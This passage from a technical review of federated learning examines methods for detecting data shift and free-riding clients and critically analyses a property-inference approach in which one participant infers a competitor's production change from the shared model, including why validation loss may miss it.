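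They use networks with ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. For a given probe input, each unit in a layer is therefore either on (1) or off (0), and the row of ones and zeros is the layer's activation pattern. The affinity of two inputs $i$ and $j$ is the share of the layer's $n_l$ units on which their patterns $a_l$ agree:

$$K_l(i,j)=1-\frac{H\big(a_l(x_i),a_l(x_j)\big)}{n_l},$$

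where $H$ counts the positions that differ. The patterns 1011 and 1001 agree on three units out of four, so their affinity is 0.75.

Like CKA, this method compares tables of similarities between inputs, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. For each layer, the server computes the Frobenius distance $d_l$ between the affinity table of the global model and that of the client's model. It then adds up the layers:

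$$D=d_1+\sum_{l=2}^{L}\Big(\prod_{r=1}^{l-1}e^{-\beta d_r}\Big)d_l.$$

The exponential factors reduce the weight of later layers when earlier layers differ. Pérez-Corral and colleagues reason that an early difference changes everything that follows, so later layers are informative only if the earlier ones agree. They set $\beta=1$ throughout.

With a probe set of 128 inputs, this choice gives the first layer a very large influence. The affinity table has over 16,000 entries, so if the first layer's entries change by 0.01 each, $d_1$ is already about 1.3 and the second layer's weight drops to 0.28. If they change by 0.05 each, $d_1$ is about 6.4 and that weight is below 0.002. This may suit detecting noisy or blurred images, which presumably affect the first layers most. It seems less suited to detecting a change in class proportions, which acts most directly on the last layer.

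To find a client that stands out, the server compares each client's divergence $D_c$ with the median over all clients in that round:

$$z_c=\frac{D_c-\text{median}}{\text{MAD}+\varepsilon}.$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the clients' values from their median, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose ten clients have divergences of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0. The median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so the last client scores 10 and the next highest scores 2. An ordinary z-score would give the last client only 2.8, because its own value inflates the mean and standard deviation used to compute the score.

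The robust score needs a reasonable number of clients, most of them normal. With two clients, both lie equally far from the median, so one always scores about 1 and the other about −1, regardless of their data. If more than half the clients change suppliers at the same time, the ones that didn't will stand out instead.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues tested the score with ten clients. They chose one at random and altered its images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or blurring them. The clients trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the altered client consistently had much higher scores than the others, and its divergence did not settle at their level as training went on.

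The results appear as plots, without detection rates, false-alarm rates or a threshold for the score. The altered client had its altered images from the first round, so the experiment shows that an unusual client stands out, but not whether a client would start to stand out after its data change, or how quickly.

Another of their experiments shows how false alarms could arise. They gave the clients increasingly unequal class proportions, without altering any images. When the proportions were very unequal, some clients deviated persistently from the rest. A server that looks at only one round can't tell such a client from one with a faulty camera. Comparing each client's score with its own earlier scores would help, since a difference due to class proportions should be present from the start.

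### Statistics that clients compute and send

A client can look at its own old and new data, so it can run the ordinary statistical tests that outside observers can't. It only has to tell the server the outcome. Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) build a system called ShiftEx on this idea in *Shift Happens*. Each client divides its incoming data into time windows and runs the examples through a fixed network to obtain their representations. It then computes two scores:

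- the MMD between the representations in the current window and those in the previous one, as a sign of covariate shift;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class proportions $P$ and $Q$ of the two windows, as a sign of label shift.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of proportions with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

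The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical class proportions to $\ln 2\approx0.69$ for proportions with no class in common. A change from 50:50 to 60:40 gives only 0.005, but that may still be detectable because chance differences are also small. Two windows of 1,000 examples each, both drawn from an even mix, have an average divergence of about 0.00025. With 100 examples per window, the average rises to about 0.0025. ShiftEx accounts for these chance differences by setting its thresholds from the scores that occur when nothing has shifted.

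The client sends both scores to the server, along with its class proportions and a summary of its representations. The server groups clients whose data have shifted in similar ways. It then gives each group an existing model that suits the new data, or trains a new one if none does.

A label shift can also raise the MMD, so the two scores don't fully separate the two kinds of shift. If a factory produces more defective runs, for example, a larger share of its sensor logs comes from those runs, which changes the logs as a whole. A high MMD with unchanged class proportions is much clearer evidence of covariate shift. Bhope and colleagues leave out concept drift, which they consider harder to detect without labelled data or expert knowledge.

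The ShiftEx experiments used 200 clients on four image datasets and 50 on a fifth dataset of satellite photos. In every window, half the participating clients received data from a new distribution, with changes such as fog, rotation or different class proportions. On the satellite photos, ShiftEx took 4 to 19 rounds to regain 95% of its earlier accuracy after each of four shifts. FedProx, a common variant of FedAvg with a single global model, took 44 rounds after the first shift and did not recover within 51 rounds after the others. In the last window, the best accuracy was 66% for ShiftEx and 37% for FedProx.

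These results show that it helps to respond to large shifts that affect half the clients, but not how often the scores flagged the right clients or whether they would catch a small shift at one client.

*FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) is designed to detect changes in the relation between input and label, which ShiftEx leaves out, and to distinguish them from label and covariate shift. Old data become misleading after the first kind of change but are still useful after the other two. Each client runs its examples through the current model and averages the outputs separately for each label. These averages form the columns of a matrix, one per class, called the client's "prototype".

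For example, a factory's model might predict an average defect probability of 0.1 for runs labelled "sound" and 0.6 for runs labelled "defective". If the defect rate rises from 2% to 5%, neither average changes, because each covers only runs with one label. If quality control starts labelling borderline runs "defective", the average for "defective" runs falls, perhaps to 0.5.

The server collects all the clients' prototypes, clusters them and sends back the cluster centres. Each client computes prototypes for its old and its new data and finds the nearest centre for each. If the nearest centres differ, the client concludes that its labels have changed meaning and trains on the new data alone. Otherwise it trains on both.

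Peng and Tang simulated concept drift by changing each label to the next one, so that every example of class 3 was labelled class 4. They rotated images to simulate covariate shift and varied the class proportions to simulate label shift. Over six time steps, their method averaged 66.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for the best rival method and 66.6% for an ideal version that knew the true groups. When clients didn't check themselves for concept drift, the average fell to 62.5%.

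The small gap to the ideal version suggests that the clients usually recognised the relabelling. But it affected every example, so it moved the prototypes as far as possible. If a factory tightened its tolerances, the prototypes would move only a little, and the nearest centre might stay the same, especially if no other factory had made a similar change.

Cormode and Ting (2025), in *Federated Data Distribution Shift Estimation*, address the same task without training a model. Their clients send sketches, which are short summaries of data from which the server can estimate the total variation (L1) distance between two distributions. Clients can update the sketches as new data arrive, so a server could use them for continuous monitoring. The method has accuracy and privacy guarantees, and Cormode and Ting also report accurate estimates in experiments. Sketches of the labels would show label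 shift, and sketches of the inputs would also show covariate shift.

### Checking that a client trained on real data

A client may also send updates without training on any data. Such free-riders receive the joint model without contributing to it, and they disguise this by sending back the previous global model or global update with some noise added. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) detects them with methods that other researchers developed as privacy attacks.

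Two of their checks use "canaries", 100 labelled examples that the server sends to every client in each round to train on alongside its own data. The server can compute each returned model's loss on the canaries, which should be unusually high if the client ignored them. Alternatively, it can compare the client's update with the gradients of the canaries and of other examples. In large networks, the gradients of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the update should be more similar to the canaries' gradients than to those of other examples only if the client trained on the canaries.

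The other two checks use the last layer of each client's update to infer the class proportions behind it. They require nothing from the clients, and the server can use random noise as auxiliary data. One check measures how much a client's inferred proportions have changed since the previous round. The other measures how closely they match a blend of equal proportions and the average over all clients, the result expected from adding noise to a global update. Recasens and colleagues tested the checks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 8 clients and with 100. In their plots, both scores clearly separate free-riders from honest clients. Free-riders' inferred proportions generally changed less between rounds than honest clients' did, presumably because successive global updates are similar.

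The check for movement since the previous round has the same form as a label-shift detector. If an honest factory's defect rate jumps, its inferred label proportions will move further than usual in that round. FRIDA flags clients whose scores are unusually high or low, so it might mistake this factory for a free-rider. It should soon stop flagging the factory, because the next round's proportions would again resemble the previous round's. To detect both free-riding and new data, a server could treat unusually small movements as a sign of the former and a single large movement as a sign of the latter.

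Either way, it would need a stricter threshold. Recasens and colleagues flag every client whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean, which worked best of the three thresholds they tried. If honest clients' scores follow a bell curve, this threshold would flag about a third of them in any given round, or two or three in a group of eight honest companies.

### What the clients have to reveal

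| Method | What clients provide besides their usual updates | Difference it is suited to | What the tests report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sattler and colleagues | Nothing | Conflicting labels | Correct grouping, model accuracy |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Principal vectors and class sizes | Different classes, inputs or labelling | Model accuracy |
| Pérez-Corral and colleagues | Nothing | Noisy, rotated or blurred inputs | Plots of scores |
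| Bhope and colleagues | Class proportions, summary of representations, two change scores | Covariate and label shift | Model accuracy, recovery time |
| Peng and Tang | Average outputs for each class | Concept drift | Model accuracy |
| Cormode and Ting | Sketches of the data | Any change in what the sketches summarise | Accuracy of the estimated distance |
| Recasens and colleagues | Nothing, or extra training on canaries | Clients that have not trained | Separation of free-riders from honest clients |

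Even the methods that need only the clients' usual updates require the server to see each update separately, which also lets it infer properties and class proportions of each client's data. To limit this in their own method, Sattler and colleagues suggest that the clients agree on a secret reordering of the parameters and apply it before sending their updates. The reordering preserves the updates' lengths and the angles between them, so the server can still group the clients and compute the average, which the clients then put back in order. But the server no longer knows which entries belong to the last layer. The activation-pattern method would not work with this reordering, because the server can't run probe inputs through a scrambled model.

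Clients that report statistics reveal more about their business, though less about their models. If manufacturers used ShiftEx, each firm would send the server its defect rate in every window, and that is a figure a competitor might try to infer. FEDDAG's principal vectors are mixtures of real examples, and the first one for a class can look much like an average example. For a manufacturer, this could be the average sensor log of a defect-free run, which might well be a trade secret. Prototypes don't contain class sizes, but an empty column shows that a client has no examples of that class. Bhope and colleagues propose processing the statistics in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the server's processor that even the server's operator can't look into.

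Reported statistics are also reliable only if clients are honest, as Bhope and colleagues acknowledge. A firm that wants to hide a change can send last month's class proportions again. Without secure aggregation, the server could compare the reported proportions with those it infers from the last layer of the firm's update. To avoid a mismatch, the firm would have to falsify its update too or leave its new data out of training. Either would make the joint model work less well for the firm.

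## Detecting a competitor's production change from the shared model

Suppose two manufacturers train a defect predictor together through a service provider that runs the server. One of them starts making a new product with a different defect rate, which changes the share of failures in its next set of labelled sensor logs. The other manufacturer wants to know when this happens, but it doesn't control the server, has no logs from the new product and may not know what kind of change to expect. Brunner and Montuoro designed their method for an observer in this position.

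The observer is an honest-but-curious client. In *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) give practical reasons why a company might only observe. Tampering with its own data might make the joint model work less well, and a partner who discovered the tampering would lose trust in the company. Passive observation is also much harder to catch. According to *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), a passive participant's outgoing messages follow the protocol, so a server that checks the size or direction of updates finds nothing unusual.

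Brunner and Montuoro count any detectable shift as a leak, even one that doesn't harm the joint model. It may be enough for the observer to notice a sudden change somewhere among its competitors, without working out which firm's data changed.

### The procedure, round by round

1. At the start of round 1, the observer saves the global weights. It also runs a probe set, taken from its own validation or test data, through the global model and saves the representations. Then it trains as usual and keeps a copy of the model it sends to the server.
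2. At the start of round 2, it saves the same things for the new global model. It can now compare two sets of weights and two sets of representations. The difference between the two sets of weights is the first update.
3. At the start of round 3, it computes the second update and compares it with the first.
4. In every later round, it repeats these comparisons and checks whether the latest scores fit the trend of the earlier ones.

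The observer can also subtract its own contribution from the shared model, which leaves the target's model or the average of the other clients' models. Brunner and Montuoro do this in all their federated experiments. It delays the first comparison by a round, because the observer recovers the first such model at the start of round 2 and needs two to compare.

After this subtraction, an observer has to measure the target's next update from the average, because the target starts the round there and not from its own old model. In the earlier example, the target moved a parameter from 0.40 to 0.34, while averaging produced 0.42. If the target's training moves it from 0.42 to 0.38 in the next round, the target's update is −0.04. Subtracting the target's previous value from its new one instead gives 0.38 − 0.34 = +0.04, which has the wrong sign. Brunner and Montuoro describe recovering the target's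 model and subtracting successive weights, but they don't specify which weights they subtract when they combine the two.

Detection always lags by one round. Updates require an extra round, but this matters only at the beginning. Once the observer has recorded a few rounds, a data switch in round 11 affects all three signals at the start of round 12.

Every score compares neighbouring rounds, so a permanent shift produces only a temporary spike. At the start of round 13, the observer is comparing two updates that come from the new data. If a defect rate rises gradually over ten rounds, there might be no spike. The observer could look for gradual changes by also comparing each model with one from much earlier, though ordinary training would increase that difference too.

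### Nine scores

Brunner and Montuoro compare weights, representations and updates (which they call gradients). For each, they use cosine similarity, a distance they call "procrustes", and CMD up to the fifth moment. The table shows what each of the nine combinations responds to, assuming "procrustes" means the formula they print, which is the Frobenius distance.

| | Cosine similarity | "Procrustes" distance | CMD |
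|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How far the whole list of weights has turned | How long the latest update is | Whether the weights have a different spread or more extreme values |
| Representations | Whether the pattern of activations has changed | How far the activations have moved | Whether activations have a different distribution |
| Updates | Whether the latest update points the same way as the last | How far apart the two updates are | Whether the entries of the update have a different spread or more extreme values |

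The method assumes that a shift in the data shows up more or less directly in the model. As evidence, Brunner and Montuoro cite Sattler and colleagues' finding that clients with similar data send similar updates, which they consider a perfect match for their situation. The finding fits less closely than that, because Sattler and colleagues compared different clients in the same round, all starting from the same model, while the observer here compares successive rounds, each starting from a different model. Sattler and colleagues' grouping test also ignores most label shifts by design.

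*IntraShuffler* is a little more relevant. It describes how the direction of a client's updates stays correlated across rounds, which lets an attacker link updates from the same client. If updates are normally correlated in this way, a sudden drop in the correlation could well mean that the client's data have changed. But the attacker in the paper sees individual updates and wants to recognise clients, so the work doesn't test whether such drops reliably indicate a change in the data.

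The printed "procrustes" formula omits the rotation used in the true Procrustes distance. If the observer puts all the numbers in one long list, the omission hardly matters, because the only possible rotation is a change of sign. For a table of activations, with a row for each probe input and a column for each neuron, the two distances can differ a lot.

Brunner and Montuoro give a range of 0 to 1 for this distance, which fits neither version. The Frobenius distance has no upper limit, and it can still reach 2 when both lists have length 1. Ding and colleagues give a range of 0 to 2 for the squared Procrustes distance between normalised representations. The experiments may have used a third variant, which also rescales one list to fit the other and stays between 0 and 1. For two single lists, this variant equals 1 minus the squared cosine similarity, so if the experiments used it, one column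 of the table would add almost no information to another.

The text also doesn't specify what makes up the sample for CMD. It could be all the parameters of one model or a neuron's activations across the probe inputs. Zellinger and colleagues intended the second, which works only for representations.

Because Zellinger and colleagues keep all values within a fixed interval, they can also prove that higher-order moments have a smaller maximum contribution. For a single neuron, the limit is about 0.55 for the second moment and 0.17 for the fifth. These limits don't apply to Brunner and Montuoro's version, which is unbounded. A few extreme values might therefore help reveal an unusual round, but they could also make the score erratic in ordinary rounds.

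### Measuring the departure from a trend

Training changes all nine scores even if everyone's data stay the same. Brunner and Montuoro therefore look at how far a score departs from its recent trend. They extrapolate linearly from the preceding $e$ rounds to the round $s$ in which the shift occurs, and compare the result with the measured score $m_s$:

$$D_s=\big|\,m_s-(a+bs)\,\big|,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the line. If the cosine similarity between successive updates has been 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68, the line predicts 0.70 for the next round. A measured value of 0.45 would be a departure of 0.25. They compute the same quantity for the validation loss, and count a score as more sensitive if it departs further from its trend than the loss does.

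They give no value for $e$, although the choice affects how reliable the result is. Suppose the scores scatter around a straight line with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently in each round. If there is no shift, the next round's score typically departs from a least-squares line by $2.4\sigma$ when the line is fitted to two rounds, $1.4\sigma$ with five rounds, and $1.2\sigma$ with ten.

A longer window reduces noise, but training curves are rarely straight. A distance that shrinks by a tenth every round might go from 1.00 to 0.66 over five rounds and reach 0.59 in the sixth. A straight line fitted to those five rounds predicts 0.56, so the observer would record a departure of 0.03 even though nothing has happened.

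The comparison with validation loss also requires a common scale, since a departure of 0.1 may be large for a cosine similarity and trivial for CMD. Brunner and Montuoro don't explain how they made the numbers comparable. One way would be to divide each departure by its typical size in rounds without a shift. The observer would need that typical size anyway to decide when to raise an alarm.

### The single-model experiment

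Brunner and Montuoro first tested the scores on a single model, where no averaging across clients dilutes the shift, before moving to several clients. They trained a network on 6,700 handwritten digits from MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the data). About half the digits were even until epoch 11, when the researchers replaced the training data with a set in which 80% were even. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001 and ran the experiment three times.

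All nine scores showed the shift, but the validation loss did not. Representations and updates responded more strongly than weights, though no single combination was clearly best. The weights' weak response is unsurprising because they largely carry over from one epoch to the next.

Brunner and Montuoro also computed the cosine similarity for each layer separately. Later layers generally reacted more than earlier ones, as expected, because a change in class proportions affects the last layer's gradient most directly. Even so, they saw no reason to prefer individual layers to the whole model.

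The shift probably changed the training of the dense layer as well as the output layer. The network has two convolutional layers, a dense layer of 128 neurons and ten outputs, with 1.2 million parameters in total. That total implies that a pooling step halves the image's height and width before the dense layer, which then holds 98% of the parameters. The output layer has 1,290, or about 0.1%. Because Adam scales its steps so that different parameters tend to move by comparable amounts, the output layer could hardly have dominated a score computed over the whole update.

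This was an easy test in several ways. Raising the share of even digits from 50% to 80% is a shift of 0.6 in L1 distance, ten times the shift when a defect rate rises from 2% to 5%. The plots average three runs, so they fluctuate less than the single run a real observer would see. The test also had no other clients, whose training could have hidden the shift.

### New images or different proportions?

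The swap at epoch 11 introduced more even digits and presumably also images the network had not trained on before. Up to then, it had trained on the same 6,700 images ten times. Brunner and Montuoro describe no control run using a new set with the old proportion of even digits, so it isn't clear how much of the reaction was due to the label shift.

New data can have a large effect even if they come from the same distribution. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on a random half of CIFAR-10 and then continued on the whole dataset. In the second phase, images from the new half tended to produce much larger gradients than those from the first half. Their network had trained to convergence on the first half, so it had probably memorised more than a network does in ten epochs at a low learning rate. The effect on MNIST may therefore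 have been smaller, but one can't tell whether it was negligible without a control run.

The uncertainty is a problem because Brunner and Montuoro assume that clients regularly replace old data with new. If the scores jump whenever a partner loads new data, the observer learns how often the partner updates its data but little about its production.

A simple control would be to save the model after epoch 10 and continue training it in three ways: on the old images, on 6,700 new images with balanced classes, and on 6,700 new images of which 80% are even. The difference between the last two runs would be the effect of the class proportions. Chance variation in the balanced set would barely matter, since with random sampling its share of even digits would typically be within 0.6 percentage points of 50%.

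The later experiments with two clients give some indirect evidence about whether the model reacts to the shift itself or just to new data. On census records, the departure from the trend grew in proportion to the size of the shift, which new data alone wouldn't explain. On images of digits and clothing, small shifts sometimes scored higher than large ones. That could be noise, but we would also expect it if much of the reaction came from the images being new.

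### No threshold and no false-alarm rate

Brunner and Montuoro know in which round the shift occurs and measure the departure there. A real observer has to judge every round, and Brunner and Montuoro give no threshold for doing so. Suppose the observer sets a threshold that a single score exceeds by chance in 1% of ordinary rounds. Over 40 rounds, the probability of at least one false alarm is 33%. With nine independent scores, it rises to 97%. The scores are surely correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but an observer who responds to any unusual value would still see many false alarms.

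The single-model experiment is too small to establish that false alarms are rare. It contains at most 30 epochs before the shift, ten in each of three runs. Even if no score had crossed a given threshold in any of them, the data would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% per epoch.

The experiments show how the scores respond to a shift, but not how often they jump without one. One could test both with the original definition of property inference, which *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes. The attacker decides whether a group makes up a fraction $t_0$ of the training data or a larger fraction $t_1$. For the factory, these might be defect rates of 2% and 5%. Many trials at each rate would show how often the observer misses a real rise and how often it reports a false one.

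The experiments covered only label shifts, and none of the data came from manufacturing. The reaction might be stronger or weaker if a new alloy changed the sensor logs but not the defect rate, or if quality control changed its definition of a defect. Both cases would be easy to test because the procedure would be the same.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. The most similar recent proposal, *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026), is a check for the server to run. It compares the weights of every pair of clients in the same round:

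$$d_{i,j}=\frac{\|w_i-w_j\|_F}{\tfrac12\big(\|w_i\|_F+\|w_j\|_F\big)}.$$

This is Brunner and Montuoro's "procrustes" formula divided by the average length of the two weight lists, which solves the problem of scale. The proposal's example is a group of hospitals whose imaging equipment differs or wears out. If clients keep receiving new data, the server would repeat the check every few rounds and exclude or regroup any client that has drifted. The proposal leaves the choice of threshold to the user.

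The only test of this check used 50,000 synthetic cancer records, split by country among ten clients. No client stood out after 100 epochs of local training, but no client's data had changed, so the test doesn't show that the check would catch one that drifted. Brunner and Montuoro's experiments always include a shift, so they don't test for false alarms when the data stays fixed.

### Does the leak matter?

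Domingo-Ferrer sees no significant privacy risk in property inference because it rarely exposes any one person, though he concedes that it may embarrass the model's producer. He worries that regulators who overestimate such risks will push developers to adopt defences like differential privacy, which can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

Brunner and Montuoro, writing more than a year before him, offer an answer on behalf of firms. Competitors know enough about each other to make use of small clues. A firm that learns when a rival's production changed might be able to guess when a new product is coming. Brunner and Montuoro think concerns like this could keep companies out of joint projects.

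Others had already distinguished the interests of a dataset's owner from those of the people in it. Zhang and colleagues describe two banks that train a model together to recognise money laundering. One bank could learn how many of the other's customers earn above a certain amount and use this in a marketing campaign. The banks never exchange updates. The attacker only queries the finished model, and needs fewer than 1,000 queries and 100 shadow models. They also apply the attack to successive releases of a model to infer how the distribution of a property has changed between them. Brunner and Montuoro's observer wants to learn something similar, but this attacker has to choose the property in advance.

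Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, make the same distinction for language models. For example, a model trained further on customer-service chats might reveal that a company mainly serves people with low incomes. They are fairly optimistic about defences, because the few properties that a firm wants to hide are often largely unrelated to the model's task. Defect prediction is an exception, because the defect rate is the share of items labelled defective, and the model learns to predict those labels.

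The two sides agree about some cases. Stelldinger and Ibrahim (2024), in *Local distribution privacy in federated learning*, argue that a client's whole data distribution needs protection when each client is one user's smartphone. Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for a very similar case. The disagreement about manufacturers is mostly over whether "privacy" covers trade secrets as well as personal facts.

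Even if the timing of a production change is secret, a competitor can use the shared model to learn of a new product before its public launch but not before production starts. The shift reaches the model only after the factory has made and inspected enough of the new product to train on it. Brunner and Montuoro therefore overstate the advantage when they suggest that a competitor could anticipate new product lines well ahead of time. The competitor also can't determine the cause of a shift from the scores, because a worn tool can change the defect rate as much as a new product can.

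The unknown false-alarm rate is a bigger problem for a partner checking whether others are keeping to a contract than for a competitor spying on them. The partner needs much stronger evidence before it accuses anyone. A competitor that already suspects a launch might still find a hint from the same scores useful, because acting on a wrong guess may do it little harm.

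## Why validation loss can miss the change

The loss on an observer's own validation data may stay flat after a competitor changes its production, as it did in the single-model experiment by Brunner and Montuoro. This can happen for four separate reasons: the validation data haven't changed, averaging dilutes the competitor's influence, a network that already separates the classes well hardly needs to change, and the loss reduces millions of parameters to one number. An observer can do more about the dilution and the single number than about the other two.

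### What a label shift does to the loss

Validation examples from before the shift measure how well the model still does its old job. To do a new job with different class frequencies, it may need to change very little. For two classes, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\ln\frac{P(x\mid 1)}{P(x\mid 0)}+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

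where $\pi$ is the share of class 1. Label shift changes only the last term. If class 1 goes from 50% to 80% of the data, the ideal log-odds rise by $\ln 4\approx1.39$ for every input. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same correction and points out that an error of a given size in log-odds can be larger or smaller as an error in probability.

Suppose the validation set is balanced and the old model gave every example a probability of 0.8 for its true class, or odds of 4 to 1. After the shift, the odds are 16 to 1 for the common class and 1 to 1 for the rare class. The loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 for the common class and rises to 0.69 for the rare one, so the average rises by about 0.15. If the old model instead gave every example a probability of 0.999, the probability for the rare class falls only to 0.996, and the average loss rises by about 0.001. An observer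 would easily overlook that rise in a training curve, and the accuracy wouldn't change.

For a shift of $\delta$ in the log-odds and a starting probability of $p$, the rise in the average loss is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2.$$

The rise depends on the square of $\delta$ because, on balanced data, the gain on one class cancels most of the loss on the other.

This calculation assumes that only the class frequencies change, that the validation set is balanced and that the model is equally confident about every example. The rise in loss doesn't depend on the model always being right. A calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8 is wrong a fifth of the time, so its loss starts higher than if it were always right, but rises by the same amount. In practice, confidence varies. If the model's confidence is 0.999 on 95% of the examples and 0.8 on the other 5%, the average loss rises by 0.009,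 and nearly nine tenths of the rise comes from the 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the model adapts fully to the new frequencies, which is more doubtful. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies a network has effectively learned can differ from those in its training data. If the model adapts only halfway, shifting its log-odds by 0.69, the loss at a starting probability of 0.8 rises by 0.04 instead of 0.15.

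### Dilution by averaging

If only one of two equal clients shifts to 80:20, the pooled data shift to 65:35, and the ideal log-odds of the joint model change by 0.62. With more clients the change is smaller still:

| Equal clients, one of which shifts | Pooled class mix | Shift in log-odds | Rise in loss, starting at 0.999 | Rise in loss, starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80:20 | 1.39 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
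| 2 | 65:35 | 0.62 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 57.5:42.5 | 0.30 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 53:47 | 0.12 | 0.000007 | 0.001 |

With ten clients, the change in class shares shrinks to a tenth, but the rise in loss shrinks to less than a hundredth because it depends on the square of the shift. An observer can avoid most of this extra reduction by computing the loss for each class separately. With ten clients and a starting probability of 0.8, the loss falls by 0.023 for the common class and rises by 0.025 for the rare one. Each change is about twenty times the change in the average loss.

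With two clients, the observer can avoid the dilution by running its validation data through the target's recovered model. Brunner and Montuoro removed the observer's contribution before computing their nine scores, but they don't say whether they did the same for the validation loss. If they measured the loss on the global model, the comparison favoured the nine scores.

The target may not notice the shift either. If it keeps its old validation data, a severe shift will show up there, and the company could hold back the update. If it replaces its validation data along with its training data, Brunner and Montuoro expect no visible effect. Its loss might even fall. In the two-client example with a calibrated model at a confidence of 0.8, the target's loss on its new data drops from 0.50 to 0.41 because the model has adapted to the more common class.

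They also write that a shift the target can't see in its validation is very unlikely to appear in the observer's. That is reasonable if both companies use old data. But in the example with refreshed data, the target's loss falls while the observer's rises by 0.03, so the observer could get a warning that the target doesn't.

### Networks that already separate the classes

When the input determines the label, as with clear images of digits, a perfect classifier does not need to change when one class becomes rarer. Real networks are imperfect, but long training can make them nearly perfect on their own training data.

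Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much class proportions matter to such a network. They trained a classifier on 5,000 photos of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test photos the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test photo. Networks that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weighting affected the labels no more than changing the random start did.

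A theoretical result for linear classifiers suggested this outcome. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, continued training moves it towards the position with the widest margin. That position depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how often each class occurs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the fading effect theoretically, including in deep networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment with cats and dogs and found the same fading.

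The evidence applies less directly to a partner whose data change, such as a factory with a new defect rate, because the examples themselves change rather than their weights. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class instead of reducing their weight, the network's predictions clearly moved towards the other class, even late in training. The example weights also still had some effect when they used L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) or batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training).

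The effect of the weights can also take longer to fade than a joint project would spend training. The BERT language model usually needs three or four passes through the training data to learn a new task, but the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. A model early in its training would therefore still be affected by a change in class proportions.

### How the gradient can turn while the loss stays flat

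Because the loss is a single number, it can't register most of the ways in which a model can change. If an update $\Delta$ moves the parameters from $w$ to $w+\Delta$, the validation loss $F$ changes by approximately

$$F(w+\Delta)-F(w)\approx\nabla F(w)\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term responds only to the part of the update that lies along the validation gradient. In a model with 1.2 million parameters, that is one direction out of 1.2 million. Near a minimum the gradient is close to zero, which leaves only the second term, and this is small for small updates.

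The direction of the update can still reveal a shift. Let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the average gradients for the two classes, so that the gradient for the whole dataset is $\pi g_1+(1-\pi)g_0$. If $g_1$ and $g_0$ are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between the gradient on balanced data and the gradient after the shift is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}}.$$

For a shift to 60:40, this gives a cosine of 0.98, or an angle of 11 degrees. For 80:20, it gives 0.86, or 31 degrees. The length of the class gradients cancels out, so the gradient of a confident network turns as far as that of an uncertain one, even though it is tiny.

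Real class gradients needn't be at right angles. If the cosine between them is −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions, a shift to 80:20 lowers the cosine between the old and new overall gradients to 0.49. If the cosine between the class gradients is 0.8, the same shift lowers the overall cosine only to 0.98. The output biases are closer to the first case, because the classes push them in directly opposite directions.

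Dilution affects the angle too. If one of two clients shifts to 80:20, the cosine for the global gradient is 0.96, and if one of ten does, it is 0.998. Like the loss, the cosine changes roughly as the square of a small shift. An observer that knows which direction to look in, for example because it estimates class proportions from the output biases, gets a signal that shrinks only in proportion to the shift.

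### When noise hides the turn

The gradient also varies randomly with each new batch or chunk of data. Suppose this random part has the same length as the systematic part. In a large network, the random parts of two updates are likely to be almost perpendicular to each other and to the systematic parts, which halves the cosine. The cosine between two successive updates is then about 0.50 without a shift, 0.49 after a shift to 60:40 and 0.43 after a shift to 80:20.

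Whether an observer can see these drops depends on how much the cosine fluctuates in ordinary rounds. If the noise is spread evenly over 10,000 independent directions, the cosine typically varies by about 0.007, and only the larger shift stands out clearly. If the noise is confined to 100 directions, the cosine typically varies by about 0.07, and even the larger shift could be due to chance.

A longer random part also makes the turn harder to detect. If the random part is three times as long as the systematic part, the cosine is 0.10 without a shift and 0.086 after a shift to 80:20. With 10,000 directions, the cosine varies by about 0.01, so one round would not be enough to tell the two cases apart. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the target would need nine times as much data to reduce the random part to the length of the systematic part.

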